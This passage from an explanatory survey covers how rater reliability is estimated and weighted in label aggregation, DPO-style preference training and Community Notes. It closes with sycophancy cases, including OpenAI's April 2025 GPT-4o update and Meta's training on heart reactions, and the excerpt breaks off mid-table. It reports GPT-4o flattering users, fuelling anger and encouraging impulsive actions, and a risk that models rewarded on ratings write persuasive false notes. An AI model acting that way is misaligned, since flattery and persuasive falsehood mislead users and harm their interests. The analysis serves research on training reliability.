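GLAD, which models difficulty, brought little improvement and took more than an hour and a half on the document task, where the Dawid-Skene method took 11 seconds. On the fifth dataset, where workers rated the emotion in a text on a numerical scale, a plain average beat every method that weighted the workers.

Bonald and Combes found that on four of their six datasets, none of the methods clearly beat a majority vote, and some did much worse. On the RTE dataset, the majority vote was wrong on 10 percent of items, EM on 16 percent and their own method on 38 percent. On the Web dataset, which had the most labels, EM was wrong on 6 percent and their method on 3 percent, compared with 14 percent for the majority vote. They had reduced every task to a two-way choice and assumed symmetric errors, which may have made their own method less accurate.

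Better labels can also improve a model trained on them. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), one type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher when trained on labels from the Dawid-Skene method than on majority-vote labels. The votes came from simulated annotators, though, so the gain with real people could be smaller.

Together, these results favour the Dawid-Skene method when each rater has labelled many items and the raters work separately. When each rater has labelled only a few items, a majority vote is hard to improve on.

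### Hidden test questions

Developers can also grade raters directly by mixing in gold questions, a small trusted reference set whose answers they already know. However, someone must establish those answers, and raters spend paid time on questions that produce no new labels.

Short tests are imprecise. On 20 questions, a rater who is right 75 percent of the time will typically score within about ten percentage points of that figure. That is usually precise enough to identify someone who is guessing on questions with several options, but not to rank competent raters.

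Gold questions can also improve the estimates from EM. The program keeps the known answers fixed during the expectation step and grades raters against both these and its estimates of the other answers. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the share of known answers, but it hardly rose for the tweets, which already had 20 answers each from raters.

The researchers also tried a 20-question test before the main work, using each worker's score only as a starting point for EM. Only the tweet workers took a real test, and the researchers simulated one for the other tasks from the workers' existing answers. The Dawid-Skene method's accuracy rose by 0.3 points on the product task and 1.2 points on the website task, and fell by 0.1 points on the tweets. The gains are small partly because later rounds of EM can override the starting values.

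The case for gold questions is stronger when agreement between raters isn't enough to estimate their reliability. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two raters, both language models, to classify how programmers used AI. Two raters are too few for the agreement formula, and the study used 400 human-labelled examples to set EM's starting values.

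Known answers also show whether a crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. Zeng and Shen proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of verified answers is enough to train an accurate classifier even if 80 percent of raters are hostile. Their algorithm uses the verified answers on items where the crowd is divided and removes the raters who get them wrong. If nearly everyone agrees, the honest raters must be part of the majority, so the algorithm can accept the majority's answer. The conditions are strict. When 80 percent of raters are hostile, the honest ones must be wrong less than 1.25 percent of the time.

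With enough gold questions, a developer would correctly estimate Ann's accuracy at 90 percent and Ben's and Cal's at 60, even if Cal copied Ben. But the log-odds weights would still count the copied vote as separate evidence. Six raters who all gave Ben's answers would have a combined weight of 2.43 and outvote Ann, although together they know no more than Ben does. To catch this, the developer has to check whether raters make the same mistakes on the gold questions, as well as how many they make.

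For preference comparisons, a developer can write gold questions only where one response is plainly better, such as a correct calculation paired with a wrong one. Passing such a test shows that a rater is paying attention and can do the arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the rater chooses between two competent answers that differ in tone.

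## Reliability weights in preference training

A developer can use raters' estimated reliability in preference training in two ways. If each comparison has several labels, the developer can combine them into one answer before training starts, giving more weight to more reliable raters. If each comparison has only one label, the developer has to adjust how strongly that label affects the model during training.

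In DPO, a label has the most influence on training when the model gives it a low probability, even if the label is wrong. Let $d = \beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}$ be the margin inside the DPO loss and $p = \sigma(d)$ the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient pushes the margin up with a weight proportional to $1-p$.

### One error rate for every label

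The early corrections assumed that chance flips a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, whoever the rater is. Eric Mitchell's label smoothing for DPO, from 2023, mixes the loss on the recorded label with the loss on its reverse:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log p - \varepsilon\log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, training on a label stops raising the model's probability for that label once it reaches 80 percent. This limits overconfidence in wrong labels, but it also limits confidence in correct ones.

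Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracted the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log p + \varepsilon\log(1-p)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the recorded label has a weight of 1.33 and its reverse a weight of −0.33. Averaged over random flips, the weighted loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels, so the flips no longer bias training, though they still make it less precise. For a simplified model with $k$ parameters and $n$ comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the shortfall in reward relative to the best policy is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{k/n}$.

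Both methods need a value for $\varepsilon$, which developers usually have to find by trial. Both also treat an expert and a guesser alike.

### RE-PO: updating reliability during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, gave each rater a reliability $\eta$ and estimated it while the model trained. The method adapts the Dawid-Skene approach, with the model's own preferences taking the place of other raters' labels. For each label, it computes the probability $w$ that the label is correct:

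$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}, \qquad \ln\frac{w}{1-w} = d + \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The second form is a weighted vote in log-odds, in which the model's prediction counts as an extra vote on every comparison. Training then minimises $-w\log p - (1-w)\log(1-p)$, which changes the pull of a label from $1-p$ to $w-p$. For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, the pull changes as follows.

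| Model's probability for the rater's choice | Weight $w$ | Pull in DPO | Pull in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

RE-PO hardly changes the effect of labels that the model agrees with, and it removes most of the effect of labels that the model strongly contradicts. With the DPO loss, the formula implies that a label with a weight near zero still pushes training weakly towards the rater's choice as long as $\eta$ is above 0.5, because $w$ is then larger than $p$. Cao and colleagues describe such a weight more strongly, as flipping the direction of training.

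A rater's new reliability is the average $w$ of their labels. In practice, the program starts every rater at 0.9 and moves each rater's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average $w$ of their labels in the current batch.

The main tests used two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and comparisons built from the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. No errors were injected, so any noise was already in the data. The models were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's answers. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5 to 35.5 percent for Mistral and from 40.8 to 44.1 percent for Llama. Noise-corrected DPO scored lower than plain DPO on both models, at 28.1 and 37.3 percent. RE-PO also improved three other preference losses on both models, though label smoothing scored higher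 than RE-PO in two of the eight pairings of loss and model.

These datasets don't identify raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one virtual rater. With a single $\eta$, RE-PO also uses one error rate, but it learns the rate. Its largest gain therefore doesn't show that it can tell good raters from bad ones. That gain, 7 points over DPO, also required the best settings. Seven other choices of starting reliability and update speed improved on DPO by 1.6 to 4.9 points.

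RE-PO did less well in an outside test. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared it with DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using one recipe throughout. RE-PO's average win rate was 49.2 percent, where 50 is a tie. Cho and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and a fixed recipe disadvantages a method this sensitive to its settings, but the result suggests that RE-PO's gains don't transfer automatically.

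### Low-reliability raters in MultiPref

MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, is a better test because it identifies its 227 human raters. RE-PO with a separate reliability for each rater raised the win rate from DPO's 28.8 percent to 31.8 percent for Mistral, and from 36.7 to 41.1 percent for Llama. These gains don't isolate the value of knowing who gave each label, because the baseline was plain DPO rather than RE-PO with one reliability shared by all raters.

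Most of the 227 estimates ended up close to 1, but a tail of raters had substantially lower values. The tail appeared with both starting reliabilities, 0.80 and 0.99, and with both models. Cao and colleagues interpret it as a group of noisy raters.

Huang and colleagues found a different distribution of reliability scores for the same people. Their scores averaged 0.646, with most between 0.5 and 0.8 and a tail below 0.4, which they traced mainly to raters who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. These scores aren't comparable with RE-PO's, because their scale also counts ties and a guesser would average 0.33. Too few labels is a less plausible explanation for RE-PO's tail, because a rater who appears in few batches stays near the starting value. But a low RE-PO score shows only that a rater disagreed with the model, which can happen because the rater was careless, had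 unusual taste or was right when the model was wrong.

### Estimating reliability before training

Huang and colleagues estimate each rater's reliability before training the language model. They convert every judgment to one of three labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and use EM to fit a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater. They then use the most probable true label instead of the majority vote, and drop the comparison if that label is a tie.

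A second step weights the remaining comparisons by agreement. Among the raters who chose a side, let $P$ be the share of total reliability behind response A. The consistency score is one minus the entropy of the split:

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s) + 1\big)$$

If four equally reliable raters are unanimous, $s$ is 1 and the weight is 0.88. A three-to-one split has a weight of 0.59, and an even split has a weight of 0.5, which is still more than half the weight of a unanimous comparison.

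The noise was real disagreement between people. Besides MultiPref, Huang and colleagues used 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so they treated each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and two related losses, and used a majority-style vote as the baseline. With Llama, DPO and MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6 to 38.3 percent, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, rose from 43.7 to 46.6. With Qwen, the length-adjusted win rate rose by about a point and the Arena-Hard score fell by about a point. The biggest gain on MultiPref was from 73.1 to 80.1, with Qwen and a loss called SimPO.

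Removing one step at a time showed where the improvement came from.

| Llama-3-8B on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on voted labels | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Consistency weights only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| New labels, ties dropped, no weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both steps | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from choosing better labels and dropping ties, whose share rose from 12 to 29 percent of comparisons. The weights helped only when added to these changes and kept mild. Using the raw score $s$ as the weight, which gives contested pairs almost no influence, brought the win rate back down to 35.5.

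### A separate weight for each comparison

A generally careful rater can still misclick. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore gave every comparison its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Their model of the recorded label is

$$P(\text{recorded label}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)m, \qquad m = 2p - 1 = \tanh(d/2)$$

Here $m$ is the agreement between the model and the rater. It is close to 1 when the model confidently prefers the rater's choice, 0 when the model has no preference, and close to −1 when the model confidently prefers the other response. At $w = 1$ the formula gives $p$, and the comparison counts as in DPO. At $w = \frac{1}{2}$ the probability is one half whatever the model prefers, so the comparison has no effect on training. At $w = 0$ the formula gives $1-p$, and training pushes the model towards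 the response the rater rejected. RE-PO is based on the same formula, with one weight per rater.

If each label had its own unconstrained weight $w$, the best fit would set $w$ to 0 wherever the model disagreed with a rater, and no disagreement would count against the model. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty that is zero at $w = 1$ and grows as the weight falls, then levels off so that it stays finite even for a complete reversal. A label keeps its full weight unless the model contradicts it strongly compared with the usual spread of margins.

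They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, after randomly flipping up to 30 percent of the labels. A reward model compared each model's responses with those of a model trained by DPO without the injected flips, so a score of 50 is a tie.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing, true rate given | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
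| Noise-corrected DPO, true rate given | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

After two passes over the data, reliability weighting maintained its win rate as the share of flipped preference labels increased, while DPO's fell by 15 points. It also beat noise-corrected DPO, even though that method was given the true flip rate. After only one pass, however, reliability weighting's win rate fell from 48.8 to 31.6 as the share of flipped labels increased.

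It is less clear that identifying wrong labels produced the gain. The method flagged only about 30 percent of the flipped labels. When 10 percent of labels were flipped, three quarters of the labels it flagged had not been flipped, although some of those may already have been wrong. Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, mixes the losses for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. It performed just as well, even though Luo and colleagues calculated that it spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels. Both methods predicted held-out preferences slightly less accurately than DPO did. Some of the benefit may come from reducing the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts, whether or not those labels are right.

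There is also a hard limit on how well a developer can tell from one label whether it was flipped. Suppose the developer knows the true preference exactly, a clean label would match it 73 percent of the time, and flipped labels are as common as clean ones. Luo and colleagues' formula implies that even the best possible test would misclassify 27 percent of the labels as clean or flipped. Estimating an intermediate weight for a single comparison requires repeated labels or some other source of structure.

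### When the model grades its own raters

RE-PO and reliability-weighted DPO both use the model's predictions as evidence of whether a label is correct, but the model learned to make those predictions from the same labels. If the model makes a mistake early in training, raters who disagree with it are given less weight, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

Suppose an early model prefers the longer of two answers with 90 percent confidence, but the longer answer is better in only half of the comparisons. A rater who always picks the better answer starts with a reliability of 0.9. RE-PO's formula gives a weight of 0.99 to the half of this rater's labels that match the model's preference and 0.5 to the rest, so the rater's reliability falls to 0.74. If the model's preferences stay the same, it falls to 0.60 at the next update. The reliability of a rater who always picks the longer answer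 rises to 0.99 at the first update.

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimates converge to the true reliabilities from any starting point, but the proof avoids the problem by assuming a model whose preferences already match the truth. To address this in practice, they start from instruction-tuned models, whose preferences are already reasonable. Early in training, $p$ is also near one half, so the weights stay close to the starting reliability and the method behaves like label smoothing. In a test with a small model and simulated raters, the estimates closely followed the reliabilities measured against GPT-4o's labels, even as the researchers corrupted more of one rater's data. The corruption was synthetic noise, which is a milder test than errors that all lean the same way. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

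Luo and colleagues use plain DPO for the first 7 percent of training steps, then begin to adjust the weights. Their proof, which covers a simpler linear model, requires this initial fit to point in roughly the right direction. Randomly flipped preference labels should not prevent that, but flips that depend on the content of the responses can, even if they are a minority. The researchers describe a case in which DPO learns the wrong direction and their method stays near that direction.

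Cho and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the timing of corrections matters. Removing both the delay before corrections begin and the rule that holds back uncertain ones lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO from 59.0 to 48.9 percent, slightly worse than no correction at all. They also compared the method's flip scores, which rate how suspect a label is, with an independent reward model's judgments on 8,000 held-out pairs. In 78 percent of comparisons, a pair whose label the reward model disagreed with had a higher flip score than one whose label it agreed with. This agreement is useful independent evidence for the scores, unless the reward model has the same bias.

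Evidence that doesn't pass through the model being trained gives better protection. Huang and colleagues get it from agreement between raters, which requires several labels per comparison and the usual assumption that raters err independently. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates users' reliability without repeated labels. It takes the two responses from different language models and uses the asymmetry between them to identify which users judge carefully. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instead learns a rule for weighting comparisons from a separate objective, so the weights depend on what that objective rewards.

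### Weighting, discarding or collecting more

Discarding suspicious labels works about as well as weighting them when the errors are obvious. Luo and colleagues compared their weighting method with one that drops the worst-fitting labels, using simulations in which they knew which labels were flipped. When flips occurred only on clear-cut comparisons, the two methods estimated the direction of preference almost equally well. When there were no flips, the discarding method had a relative error of 0.72, against 0.18 for weighting and 0.16 for DPO, because it still threw away good labels.

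Tests on language models gave similar results. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar-60k, a fairly clean dataset, and found that ROPO, a method that down-weights and filters out uncertain comparisons, won only 26 percent of the time against DPO. After they flipped 30 percent of the labels, it won 69 percent. PLC-DPO won 50 and 72 percent in the same two tests. Discarding comparisons is therefore risky for a developer who doesn't know the error rate. Filtering with an outside reward model has other drawbacks. *PORT* (2026) cites the extra computation, the reward model's own errors and the loss of whole pairs when only part of the text is at fault.

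Huang and colleagues' test is less informative. Dropping labels that raters had marked as unsure gave a win rate of 36.1 percent, against 38.3 percent for the full method, but this filter removed only 4 percent of the labels. A filter that dropped as many comparisons as their method did would have been a fairer baseline. Because most of their gain came from new labels and dropped ties, their results support careful selection at least as much as weighting.

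It is also unclear whether reversing a suspected label is better than ignoring it. Cho and colleagues found that down-weighting alone won 53.4 percent of comparisons with DPO, while their full method, which also reverses labels, won 59.0 percent. But Luo and colleagues' method matched PLC-DPO without reversing any labels. The settings they used for the language model never let a weight fall below about 0.54, so the method nearly ignored suspicious labels.

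None of these papers tested spending the same budget on more labels, so the comparison between weighting and collecting more labels rests on theory. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which labels are randomly flipped. A flip rate of 20 percent multiplies the number by 2.8, and a rate of 30 percent multiplies it by 6.3. By this measure, adding two more labels to each existing comparison is less efficient than labeling new comparisons once. If three raters are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. This lowers the multiplier from 2.8 to 1.6 but triples the labels per comparison, so the total number of labels needed is multiplied by 4.8.

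Those repeated labels also let a developer grade raters without relying on the model. If a developer already has them and knows who gave each label, the best choice is probably to estimate each rater's reliability first and then weight the labels mildly, since this takes little computation. If each comparison has only one label and the errors are mostly random, buying more comparisons is safer.

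## Shared bias and real disagreement among raters

Collecting more comparisons helps when labels are wrong at random. But raters may also disagree because they have no settled opinion or because they value different things, and they may agree because most of them share a bias. A weight based on agreement can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on how often a rater agrees with the others.

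### Error, instability, values and bias

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to quit a job and sell homemade candles. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that the figures don't add up. A rater might prefer the first answer for any of four reasons.

| Reason for choosing the praise | If the rater judges the same pair again | Effect of an agreement-based weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error, such as a misclick | Usually chooses the other answer | Rightly lowers the rater's influence |
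| No settled opinion | May choose either answer | Lowers the rater's influence, unless the wording pushes everyone the same way |
| Different values, such as caring more about encouragement | Chooses the praise again | Lowers the influence of the smaller group |
| A bias towards flattery that most raters share | Chooses the praise again | Raises the influence of biased raters |

Shared bias does the most damage when a minority rater is right. In a hypothetical set of comparisons, the more accurate answer is also the more flattering one 60 percent of the time. Four raters each choose the more flattering answer 90 percent of the time, and their lapses are independent. A fifth, Dana, always chooses the more accurate answer. Any two of the four agree on 82 percent of comparisons, and Dana agrees with each of them on 58 percent. The agreement formula gives the following estimates from these figures.

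| Rater | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 90% | 58% |
| Dana | 60% | 100% |

With log-odds weights, the other four raters each get a weight of 2.20 and Dana gets 0.41. Dana's vote decides the result only when the other four split evenly, so the weighted vote picks the accurate answer 62 percent of the time, while Dana alone would pick it every time.

The estimates correctly measure how well each rater finds the more flattering answer. Adding an independent rater can reveal that some raters are copying others. Here, though, one set of accuracies perfectly fits every pair of raters, and it would still fit if more raters with the same bias were added, so adding them would not reveal the bias.

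### How Community Notes separates viewpoint from quality

Differences of values are easier to handle when they follow a pattern, and Community Notes, a crowdsourced fact-checking program on the social network X, relies on one. Users write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The program began in 2021 as Birdwatch, and its original paper is *Birdwatch* (2022). Meta has since introduced its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to its *Community Notes* page.

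The algorithm predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The baseline $\mu$ reflects how readily people call notes helpful in general, and the rater term $i_u$ reflects how generous this user is. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note term $i_n$ is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. A program finds all these numbers by minimising the squared prediction errors, plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. It infers the scale from who tends to agree with whom, without any labels marking users as left or right.

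X uses only the note term to decide whether to show a note. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the core rule is that X shows a note if its note term is at least 0.4. X has changed details of the scoring over time.

Suppose 100 users rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint factor of +1 and twenty have −1. The baseline is 0.3, every rater term is zero, and we ignore the penalty. Everyone in the larger group finds note A helpful, and nobody in the smaller group does. Three quarters of each group find note B helpful.

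| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 80 | 80 | 60 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Viewpoint factor | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.20 | 0.45 |

For note A, the equations are $0.3 + i + f = 1$ and $0.3 + i - f = 0$, which give a note term of 0.2. Note A has the higher average, but X would show only note B. In this simple case, the note term is the midpoint of the two sides' averages minus the baseline, so the side with 20 users counts as much as the side with 80.

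The algorithm protects minority raters whose disagreement follows the main divide between users, but not a rater who is right when both sides are wrong. For example, a note that wrongly names Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania might please people of every political view, and the algorithm would treat the few correct objections as noise.

### When the platform rewards agreement

In September 2022, X began scoring raters too. A user's score, called Rating Impact, rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New users need a minimum score before they can write notes.

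Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between the viewpoint product and the actual rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53, so viewpoint predicted their ratings less well. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

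The researchers interpret this as conformity. In their model, a user reports a mixture of a private view $r$ and the outcome $m$ that the user expects the platform to reach:

$$a = \rho\, r + (1-\rho)\, m$$

A user who thinks a note is worthless ($r = 0$), expects the platform to call it helpful ($m = 1$) and has $\rho = 0.4$ reports 0.6, which is closest to "somewhat helpful". If users respond this way, rewarding agreement changes the data as well as the weights, and later reweighting cannot fully recover what the minority rater really thought.

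The evidence for conformity is suggestive but not conclusive, because X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time and there was no similar group of users without the new score for comparison. Still, long-standing users' viewpoint factors shifted more than newcomers' did, as expected if users were conforming.

### Predictable raters and perceptive raters

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by stability instead. They first fit the usual model, then compute its average squared prediction error on each user's ratings, $\hat\sigma_u^2$, and weight those ratings by $1/\hat\sigma_u^2$. Users can disagree with the majority and keep their influence if they do so predictably. On X's data, this weighting lowered the average absolute error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7 percent.

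Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, argue that such a weight favours the wrong people, because the ratings of a strict partisan are easy to predict, and so are those of someone who calls every note helpful. In data from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the weight rose sharply with how extreme a rater's viewpoint was.

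For example, suppose every note's quality term is either 0.2 or −0.2. The ratings of a partisan who ignores quality miss the model's prediction by 0.2 each time, so the average squared error is 0.04 and the weight is 25. A careful rater who responds to quality, but with random errors of about 0.3, has an average squared error of 0.09 and a weight of 11. The partisan counts more than twice as much while adding no information about quality. Better predictions of ratings don't answer this objection, because a method can predict partisans' ratings very well and still misjudge the notes.

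Goyal and colleagues instead multiply the note term by a sensitivity $\rho_u$ for each rater (a different quantity from the $\rho$ in the conformity model), which measures how strongly the rater's scores respond to quality. If $d_{un}$ is what remains of a rating after subtracting the baseline, rater term and viewpoint product, the estimate is

$$\hat\rho_u = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \sum_n d_{un}\, i_n + \lambda\big)}{\sum_n i_n^2 + \lambda}$$

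where $\lambda$ pulls raters with little history towards the ordinary value of 1. With 100 ratings and $\lambda = 1$, the partisan gets a sensitivity of 0.2 and the careful rater about 1. On high-traffic notes, the method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings than X's model to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the score a note would get from a very large number of ratings, since nobody has a list of the notes' true quality.

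This weight also measures agreement, but with a consensus that spans both political sides. If a rater agrees with that consensus on half the notes and contradicts it equally strongly on the other half, the products in the sum cancel. The rater's sensitivity is then 0.2, the same as the partisan's, even if the rater is right every time.

### The note term as a reward for language models

A developer could also use the note term to train a language model. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people who work on Community Notes at X, proposed letting both people and language models write notes while only people rate them. The ratings would then train the models to write better notes.

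They suggest training a reward model to predict how various kinds of users would rate a note, computing the expected note term from those simulated ratings, and using that expected value as the reward. A language model trained this way would learn to write notes like B in the example, whereas training on the average rating would teach it to write notes like A.

The proposal lists several risks. A model that maximises helpfulness ratings may become good at writing persuasive but false notes, especially if it can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. It may also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so the researchers suggest rewarding novel approaches too. Too many notes could also overwhelm the human raters.

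The first risk is the most serious for training. When people write the notes, an error that both sides find plausible does harm only if someone happens to write it. Reinforcement learning would search for such errors if they scored well. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a trained model, and published results from training on this reward are hard to find.

### Opinions that change when the question is repeated

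All these methods assume that raters have opinions to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a similar problem affects human feedback for language models. They sort recorded preferences into four categories.

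| Category | Example of one rater's scores for the same response | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion, but the task demands an answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: a judgment made up on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
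| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 91 and 50 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | 63 and 85 for agreement with a statement about insurrection | Use for training |

Three main checks measure how consistent a rater is. A repeat check asks the same question again later, a framing check asks it in different words, and an order check swaps the positions of the two responses. For comparisons, the score on each check is the share of cases in which the rater's choice stays the same, and a score near 0.5 is no better than chance.

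The paper reports data only for the repeat and framing checks. For the repeat check, the researchers took 44 cases from PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, in which the same person had scored identical responses at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. These shares don't show how common each category is among all ratings, because the sample contains only inconsistent ones. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a plausible preference about the content. The overall rate of inconsistency is unclear because the paper gives it as 20 percent of similar pairs in one place and about 55 percent in another.

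The framing check used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of 281 cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both prompts asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but their average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. Here the wording shifted the group's average, so asking more people would not remove its effect.

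The paper claims that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. That figure may combine two tests, since an appendix lists 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

That test's measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. It divides the variance of a rater's scores on one theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. But prompts within a theme differ in severity, so a rater who carefully separates mild from severe requests can look less consistent than one who gives every prompt on the theme a 90. This may partly explain the finding that consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher.

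The order check and the weighting are proposals. A rater's reliability would combine the scores from the three checks with a fourth score for whether the rater's answers to related questions are consistent. This reliability would then be the training weight on that rater's labels. If a rater's four scores were 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, averaging them would give a weight of 0.8, while the stricter rule of taking the lowest score would give 0.6.

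The repeat check is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats give only a rough score, as does a short test of gold questions. They leave open whether filtering or weighting on such scores would improve a reward model.

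### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and that this had probably amplified the shift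 towards sycophancy.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part" in combination, although each had looked beneficial on its own. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It didn't publish the weights of the reward signals or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more simply that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

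An added signal can have this effect even when raters are careful and sincerely report which answers they like. Suppose the primary reward model scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The honest answer wins only if the thumbs signal has less than half the primary signal's weight.

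OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one probably had much the same bias as the new training signal. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were right, but they were a minority, and weighting raters by their agreement with users would have reduced their influence.

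### Meta's training on "Love" reactions

An experiment at Meta isolated the effect of user reactions more clearly, because the company changed only the weight on them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used as its signal the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can add to a response from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to use the chatbot in the following week.

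The researchers used three reward models. The first predicted which responses expert annotators would find more helpful, and the second penalised unsafe responses. The third, Love, estimated the probability that a response would receive a heart. They trained it on a million examples, in which they raised the share of responses with hearts to 10 percent. Each reward model had its own set of training prompts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

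Meta then tested the three resulting chatbots on real users, with at least a million prompts per chatbot. The table shows the change in hearts from this live test alongside results from other tests of the same models.

| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
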